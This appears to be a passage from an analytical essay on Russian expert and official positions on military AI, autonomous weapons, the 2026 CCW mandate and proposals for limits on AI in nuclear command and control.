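Stefanovich argues in the 2025 article that nobody can call a disruptive technology strictly stabilising or destabilising. Its effect depends on how a country uses it, and almost any action prompts a reaction. For example, American missile defences led Russia to develop new ways of delivering nuclear warheads, and the United States then cited these weapons to justify developing its own arsenal. Hypersonic weapons could let countries keep fewer missiles, because each is more likely to reach its target.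 Conventional versions might also let a country at war delay using nuclear weapons.

This is more cautious than his 2019 suggestion that AI strengthens stability if it helps missiles survive an attack and penetrate defences. The earlier reasoning has some force, because a country that is certain to suffer retaliation has little to gain from striking first. The argument is strongest for survival, since software that moves a mobile launcher out of danger is useful mainly to the country under attack.

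A warhead that AI helps to evade interceptors can do so in a first strike as well as in retaliation. If AI also makes the warhead more accurate, it becomes a better weapon against silos, radars and command posts. According to Arbatov, hypersonic weapons pose a further problem because ground radars cannot determine their path in time. A country that launches on warning would therefore have to decide whether to launch as soon as its satellites detected an attack, and satellites periodically give false alarms.

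The number of gliders also matters. With a few, Russia could be confident that some warheads would get through American defences, but the gliders could not destroy submarines at sea. Several hundred accurate gliders, together with a reliable way of finding submarines, would look much more like preparation for a first strike.

Stefanovich applies his own rule somewhat unevenly. He writes that Russia's hypersonic weapons have so far had more of a stabilising effect, but warns that new technologies may be "extremely destabilizing" if the United States tries to preserve Western advantages in them while minimising nuclear arsenals. An American analyst could use the same reasoning to conclude that American weapons are stabilising and Russian ones destabilising.

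The Russian government's position is less ambivalent. According to Stefanovich, its nuclear deterrence policy of November 2024 identifies drones, hypersonic weapons, directed-energy weapons and space-based anti-satellite weapons as threats. His own view is that such technologies could also help prevent a nuclear war.

### Arbatov and negotiated limits

Arbatov has written a great deal about new weapons but very little about AI. *Nuclear Deterrence* does not discuss AI, though it mentions autonomous underwater drones. In *A New Era of Arms Control* he notes that unmanned vehicles could operate with AI and proposes controlling them by vehicle type and maximum tested range. He also worries that automated command systems could escalate a local conflict.

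In *Arms and Diplomacy* (2020), Arbatov quotes other specialists who put AI at the end of a long list of technologies that supposedly make traditional arms control obsolete. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Disarmament in a Polycentric World* (2024), he calls for extending arms control to the newest weapons and disruptive technologies but does not discuss AI.

Arbatov's general view of deterrence helps explain why AI gets so little attention. Engineers design weapons for particular military tasks, and officers write plans around what those weapons can do. In a crisis, political leaders may then find that the weapons and plans leave them few choices. Arbatov concludes that deterrence can support international security only alongside negotiated limits. He sees AI as another reason to keep negotiating by the existing method.

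He also thinks that earlier technical changes were greater. In the 1970s and 1980s, missiles with several warheads led to a fivefold increase in nuclear warheads, while the number of delivery vehicles stayed the same. Satellites could detect the silos but not the warheads inside the missiles, so arms control looked impossible. START I solved the problem by letting inspectors examine the missiles' upper stages and banning the encryption of missile test data.

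That experience is useful for drones, because inspectors can count vehicles and governments can observe tests. Even for drones, Yevtodyeva and Oznobishchev expect the growing market to be a major obstacle to control in *Military Unmanned Systems*. They also expect manufacturers to adapt their products to export categories with looser rules.

Treaty limits based on delivery vehicles and tested range are much less useful for a program that assesses missile warnings or searches ocean data for submarines than they are for missiles. The program has neither feature, and its owner can copy it. Arbatov concedes that past negotiators never managed to limit the accuracy of nuclear weapons or anti-submarine defences. AI could improve both, so his history of successful treaties is less reassuring about AI than it first appears.

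He is still right that it would be absurd to give up limits on nuclear weapons because software is hard to control. He cites models of a nuclear exchange in which the attacker destroys no more than half of the other side's forces and uses 20 per cent more weapons than it destroys. Better targeting might improve that ratio, but a cap on warheads would still restrict how many targets the attacker could hit.

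### Confidence in retaliation and the choice to use AI

Karasev asks how AI would affect a country's ability to retaliate. Horowitz, a political scientist who worked at the US Department of Defense from 2022 to 2024, also asks how a country's confidence in that ability affects its choice of AI. A government that trusts its forces to survive an attack has little reason to accept an unreliable system for the sake of speed, but one that fears losing them might be more willing to automate its response or put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted to do this than the United States.

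Karasev does not assume that commanders will adopt AI carelessly, since armed forces want their systems to work and leaders want to keep control of nuclear weapons. The greatest danger comes early, when people expect more from a technology than it can do. Later, accidents may make people trust it too little, even after it has improved. That could cancel the benefit he expects in early warning, because an officer might ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm.

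If both arguments are right, a vicious circle is possible. AI helps one country find another's submarines, and the second country loses confidence in its ability to retaliate. It then adopts faster and less reliable systems, which make an accidental war more likely. The circle could also begin if the second country wrongly believed its submarines were no longer safe.

Russia's history partly supports Horowitz's argument. According to *Arms and Diplomacy*, the Soviet Union began work in the 1980s on what later became the Avangard glider and the Poseidon drone, to get past the missile defence that President Reagan planned. Fear that retaliation might fail helped to produce an autonomous nuclear weapon. Horowitz explains Russian interest in uncrewed nuclear systems mainly by Russia's perceived weakness in conventional forces. He also argues that authoritarian leaders may prefer machines because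 they distrust their own soldiers. Russia fits both explanations, so its example cannot show which matters more.

More survivable nuclear forces do not seem to have made Russia much more cautious. By 2019 Arbatov considered the nuclear balance far more stable than in 1990, with most warheads on submarines or mobile missiles, yet Russia was still developing Poseidon and planning to launch on warning. He infers that Russian planners think retaliation using only the forces that survived an attack would not be destructive enough. If so, protecting more submarines and mobile missiles might not be enough to discourage risky uses of AI unless the leadership also accepted that a smaller retaliation could deter an attack.

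## Autonomous weapons, the Geneva talks and proposals for limits

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts arms with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Karasev writes that the diplomats' main concern is that militaries increasingly give software part of an operator's authority to kill. A weapon that picks its own targets might mistake civilians for soldiers, or cause more civilian harm than the military gain justified. It might also be hard to determine who was responsible.

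### From informal meetings to the 2026 agreement

According to the PIR Center's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024), the talks began with three informal meetings of experts. In 2016 the member states set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. Its tasks included describing the main features of these weapons, examining how the laws of war apply to them and analysing how the weapons affect regional and global stability.

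In 2017 the group agreed that the CCW was a suitable place to discuss the subject, that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, and that states must ensure accountability for what their weapons do. In 2018 it produced ten possible guiding principles. Under one of them, a state that develops such a weapon should consider the risks of hacking, false data and acquisition by terrorists. The member states approved eleven principles in 2019, but none is legally binding.

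Members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at the review conference in November 2026 Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), most states came to the conference in favour of a legally binding agreement. Early on 21 November the 128 parties agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument on autonomous weapons over the next two years.

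The mandate refers to an "instrument", which could be a binding protocol or a political declaration. A mandate to negotiate would have pointed towards a treaty. Løvold expects that any attempt to make the instrument binding could be delayed further at a later CCW meeting. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The parties have at least given themselves a text to produce and a date. The conference president, Julien Thoni, wants the work to establish which weapons the laws of war forbid and which ones states could regulate.

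### Russia's official position

Russia's position has changed little since it submitted a working paper in 2018. Russia restated it in 2024 in a document for the UN Secretary-General. In 2025, Russia's *Документ Российской Федерации во исполнение резолюции ГА ООН 79/239*, submitted under a General Assembly resolution, extended most of the same arguments to military AI in general.

Moscow wants the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts to remain the forum for autonomous weapons, because the group weighs humanitarian concerns against "legitimate defense interests" and decides by consensus. It calls a move to any other forum counterproductive. For military AI more broadly, it also accepts the UN Disarmament Commission and existing arms control bodies, but it condemns the Western-organised summits on responsible military AI as exclusive and destructive. Russia also has a practical reason to prefer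 the CCW, since the General Assembly can adopt a text by majority vote and Russia has no veto there.

Russia complains that the talks lack an agreed definition. In 2024 it proposed defining a lethal autonomous weapons system as a fully autonomous unmanned device, "other than ordnance", that carries out combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator". Ordnance normally means munitions such as bombs and missiles, so the definition could exclude loitering munitions that find and attack their own targets, which are among the weapons that worry campaigners most.

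The US Department of Defense uses a broader test, which Karasev quotes. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It makes no difference that an officer launched it, or that somebody could still call it off. (The Americans treat weapons with such supervision as a separate category of autonomous weapon.)

The Russian definition also fits poorly with Russia's own safety requirements. Russia wants the control system of an autonomous weapon to let an operator, or a higher-level control system, change how the weapon is working or switch it off. If an operator is watching and can intervene, it is hard to say that the mission proceeds without any operator involvement, as the definition requires. On a literal reading, a ban based on this definition would apply to almost nothing that an army would want to buy.

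Russia argues that existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. Armies may not attack civilians or use force indiscriminately, whatever software they use, and the official who assigns the mission and orders the weapon's use is responsible for it. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of new weapons. Russia opposes a common procedure for these reviews and points out that states don't have to publish the results.

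The group had already agreed in 2017 that the law applies. It is harder to decide whether general rules give a programmer or an officer enough guidance about a particular machine. Suppose a country's software misclassifies one civilian lorry in fifty as military. Its lawyers might approve the weapon only for open desert, or they might also approve it for use near a town. If the review stays secret, other countries cannot know which error rate the lawyers accepted or whether anyone measured it.

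Russia accepts human control, a less negative position than its reputation suggests. The 2024 document lists eight ways to exercise it, including limits on types of target, on the duration and area of an operation, and on the scale of use. It also lists timely intervention, testing in real conditions and trained operators. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended several of the same limits in 2021, in very similar words, but it wanted them in binding rules, while Russia wants each state to choose its own methods.

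For the same reason, Russia rejects "meaningful human control", the demand that a person keep real and not merely formal control over the use of force. In 2017 it still accepted that the concept might be useful to the talks, but it now says that such categories have no general relation to law and only politicise the discussion. In 2025 it added predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability to the concepts it wants to keep out of the talks. Since Russia lists greater reliability first among its own methods of control, its objection must be to an international standard by which others could judge Russian weapons.

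Russia opposes a binding ban. It sees no convincing grounds for one, fears harm to civilian research, and argues that humanitarian principles alone cannot justify a prohibition. It also objects to sorting weapons into "bad" and "good" according to the political preferences of some states. This objection could be a problem for Thoni's plan. Russia also maintains that autonomous weapons can be more accurate than people, who get tired and make mistakes.

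In 2018 the head of the Russian delegation, Vladimir Yermakov, doubted that the Geneva talks had much of a future because no functioning autonomous weapons existed. By 2024 Russia was calling it "common knowledge" that such weapons can outperform human operators, but it cited no test or battle in which one had.

Gerald Mako's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), published by the US Military Academy's Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war, compares the claim with Russia's conduct in Ukraine. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, a 120 per cent rise in civilian casualties from these weapons. Some Russian drones trail a fibre-optic cable that resists jamming, so the operator keeps control and can abort the attack. Russian forces have deliberately targeted civilians with these drones too.

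Mako concludes that Russia's AI-assisted drones have so far weakened compliance with the laws of war. The attacks with cable-guided drones are poor evidence for this, because people chose the targets and so the attacks show little about how well software would tell a soldier from a civilian. They are much better evidence against leaving human control to each state's discretion. Even perfect control does not protect civilians from an operator who means to kill them, and a government that tolerates such killings is unlikely to enforce strict rules of its own on autonomous weapons.

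### Where the IMEMO researchers differ from the government

In 2020 Karasev criticised the governments that refused to draw up a binding ban on developing and producing autonomous weapons. He called their refusal "a significant step backward" and named Russia, the United States, Israel, South Korea and Australia. Bogdanov and Yevtodyeva published "Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems: Landscape and Prospects" in *Polis* in 2022.

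He also reported Yermakov's objections, which have some force, since it is hard to ban a weapon that nobody can define. But governments can work out a definition while they negotiate, and a ban is easier to agree on before armies depend on the weapon. CCW members banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before they were widely used. Karasev gives an example from information security, where the Russian and American presidents issued a joint statement on building confidence in 2013 even though their countries had no common terminology.

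Karasev also disagrees with the Russian government about where to negotiate. He thinks like-minded countries may have to settle rules among themselves before wider or bilateral agreements become possible, whereas the government regards such forums as divisive. His approach avoids the Russian veto, but the countries most willing to accept limits may not be the ones building the most advanced weapons.

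Yevtodyeva and Oznobishchev explain why limits would be hard to enforce even if governments wanted them. In their study of unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels, they expect the market to grow and export categories to loosen, and they identify two gaps in export controls. Technology can move without goods crossing a border, for example when a company sends design files to a foreign partner. Some of the largest producers and exporters also do not follow the relevant agreements, so a buyer that one country refuses can go to another.

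Software can be even harder to control than drones. Karasev notes that members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, added intrusion software to their lists in 2013. In 2017 they exempted technology for disclosing security flaws and responding to cyberattacks. Defenders need to exchange such information quickly, but he argues that the exemptions also opened a nearly legal route for spreading cyber weapons. Targeting software would raise a similar problem, since a program that recognises vehicles for a traffic authority could also recognise them for a drone.

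These obstacles weaken the case for relying on export controls. They matter less for a ban on use, because a government can forbid its own army to let drones choose human targets without knowing who else has bought them. Checking that other governments do the same would still be very difficult, because a software update might turn a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous one overnight.

Stefanovich is closer to the official position than Karasev. He thinks abolishing all autonomy in combat systems is unrealistic, and he does not call for a treaty. But he worries that autonomous weapons blur human responsibility for killing, while the government treats responsibility as already settled by existing law.

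### Proposals for nuclear and other military AI

Because universal rules are hard to agree on, Stefanovich suggests that countries begin with unilateral statements. Each country would say what it considers acceptable in given circumstances and what is always unacceptable and would lead to rapid escalation. A nuclear power might declare, for instance, that it will never let software order a launch, or that it would regard tampering with its early-warning data as preparation for an attack. Countries could make these statements without first agreeing on a definition, and no other country could veto them.

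His examples are the commitments by Russia and other countries not to be the first to place weapons in space, and the American initiative on the responsible military use of AI. He calls them far from ideal but perhaps good enough as first steps. The American example is surprising because Russia rejects the Western idea of "responsible" use, arguing that it rests on contentious criteria unknown to international law. He and the Russian government both want to avoid a ban, but only he sees anything worth copying in the American alternative.

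A unilateral statement is also easy to withdraw, as Russia showed in August 2025 when it ended its moratorium on intermediate-range missiles. Statements about software are harder to verify than statements about missiles, because outsiders can see a missile deployment but usually can't see a change in a program. If a government threatened rapid escalation and a cyberattack of uncertain origin then crossed its stated line, it would have to respond quickly or lose credibility.

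Stefanovich also proposes partial transparency about the chain of decisions between an operator and a weapon. He wants some openness about early-warning procedures, and he also mentions anti-ship missiles and air and missile defence. These weapons already use a good deal of automation because an attack may leave only seconds to respond. A navy could disclose when its air defences may fire without a separate order and how the crew can stop them, while keeping the radar's performance secret. An opponent would then have less reason to mistake an automatic response for a political decision.

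Stefanovich adds that openness could help specialists, start-ups and other non-governmental organisations take part in developing military AI. Armed forces will worry more about what an enemy could learn. If a state disclosed that two officers must confirm an alarm, for example, an enemy would know whose communications to cut. Russia's official position allows some openness. In 2024 Russia accepted a voluntary exchange of good practice on weapons reviews, subject to national security and trade secrets. In its 2025 submission, it also treated sharing information on how states apply the 2019 guiding principles as a way to build confidence and transparency. Russia did not offer in either document to disclose the chain of decisions for a particular weapon.

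The third proposal is for shared glossaries of terms such as "artificial intelligence", which would help unofficial experts talk while governments are not talking constructively. Stefanovich cites the lexicon of space security that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research published in 2023, but concedes that a glossary "could become a problem in itself". As the Geneva talks show, a government that insists on an agreed definition before going further can use the search for one to delay everything else. The risk is smaller among unofficial experts, because nobody's legal obligations depend on the wording.

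Romashkina and Stefanovich returned to the subject in their chapter on AI in the *Strategic Review*. Bogdanov and colleagues report in their introduction that AI does not lend itself to traditional arms control, but that governments could discuss the principles and limits of its use in commanding strategic nuclear forces, to prevent a conflict from escalating out of control.

This modest aim suits military AI better than a treaty that counts weapons. Two governments could agree, for example, that no program may issue a launch order and that a separate sensor must confirm any alarm from AI software. Neither could inspect the other's command posts to check compliance. But both would have some interest in keeping the promise, since a false alarm endangers the country whose software produces it as well as the country wrongly suspected of attacking. They would be most likely to break it in a crisis,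 when leaders might think they had no time to wait for a second sensor.

### The charge of cynicism

In his 2025 article, Stefanovich accuses the United States of trying to impose its views on "meaningful human control", primarily in nuclear command. He argues that this ignores how sensitive the area is, and he finds it rather cynical because the United States has declared its interest in using AI there and has brought in private companies. His example is Lattice, a program by the American company Anduril that is to autonomously exchange and process data from military satellites, including those used for early warning.

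American policy is more consistent than this suggests. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government can follow that principle and still use AI to process satellite data. The phrase "human control" is also less American than Stefanovich implies. On autonomous weapons, US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and American diplomats in Geneva have resisted the phrase "meaningful human control".

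The case for human control rests on the danger that a machine will misread a harmless event and nobody will stop it. That danger would exist even if Washington were being cynical. To rebut this argument, Stefanovich would have to show that people add nothing useful to the decision or that requiring human control would make nuclear forces less safe, and he argues neither. His own concern about officers who see a crisis only through a machine's conclusions supports the case for human control.

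Stefanovich's best evidence is in a footnote about Lavender, software that Israel has used to designate targets in Gaza. He cites it as a case in which people approved what an AI-assisted system had suggested. Such approval can become a formality, especially if an officer has a long list and little time. A promise to keep a human in charge of the final decision therefore guarantees less than it seems to if software has already determined what that human sees. This is a good criticism of the Biden–Xi formula, and it supports a stricter standard of human control, including rules for the software that prepares the decision.

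The point about sensitivity is stronger when applied to verification. No nuclear power will let a rival examine its command software, so a pledge would have to rest largely on trust. Russia has a particular reason for caution because of Perimetr, which, according to Topychkanov, starts the retaliation if nobody answers its requests. A strict rule that a person must approve every launch might force Russia to change the system or describe publicly how it works. Stefanovich does not give this as a reason, but it would explain some reluctance in Moscow better than American hypocrisy does.

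### Great-power identity as an explanation

Most accounts explain Russia's position in Geneva by its military interests. Russia trails the United States and China in AI, its arms industry makes unmanned vehicles, and it wants to develop them without foreign restrictions. A rival explanation in the academic literature, based on Russian statements to the CCW between 2014 and 2022, emphasises Russia's view of itself as a great power. On this account, Moscow wants a world with several centres of power and insists that the other great powers treat it as an equal. It therefore dislikes standards drafted by a group of Western states and values a forum in which nobody can overrule it.

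The main argument for looking beyond military interests is that a country that has fallen behind might be expected to favour limits on the leaders. This is a real puzzle, but it has simpler explanations. Russia may doubt that the United States would obey a ban, or it may see cheap autonomous weapons as a way to offset its weaknesses elsewhere. Any state would also like to keep a veto, whatever it thinks of its place in the world. In the literature, identity is said only to help guide Russia's position, not to cause it in a straightforward way.

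The IMEMO texts partly support this explanation. Stefanovich's complaint about American attempts to impose views and his warning that Washington is pursuing superiority in new technologies both fit it closely. He also attributes other countries' hypersonic programmes partly to a desire for status, citing an Indian minister who said that a successful test had put India in a select group of nations. Karasev's position fits less well. He blames Russia and the United States alike for refusing a binding document, and he would let smaller groups of countries make the first rules. The obstacles that Yevtodyeva and Oznobishchev identify are commercial and technical and have little to do with status.

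These authors do not speak for the Russian government, so their articles cannot establish its motives. The great-power explanation led to a prediction in 2022 that Russia would keep resisting new rules. Russia's conduct up to November 2026 matches that prediction, but an explanation based on military interest would have led to the same one. The great-power explanation also led to the suggestion that Russian policymakers might respond better to arguments about escalation and nuclear deterrence than to humanitarian ones. Romashkina and Stefanovich's proposal for talks on AI in nuclear command fits that suggestion, and such talks would let Russia take part as one of the two largest nuclear powers instead of as one of 128 parties.
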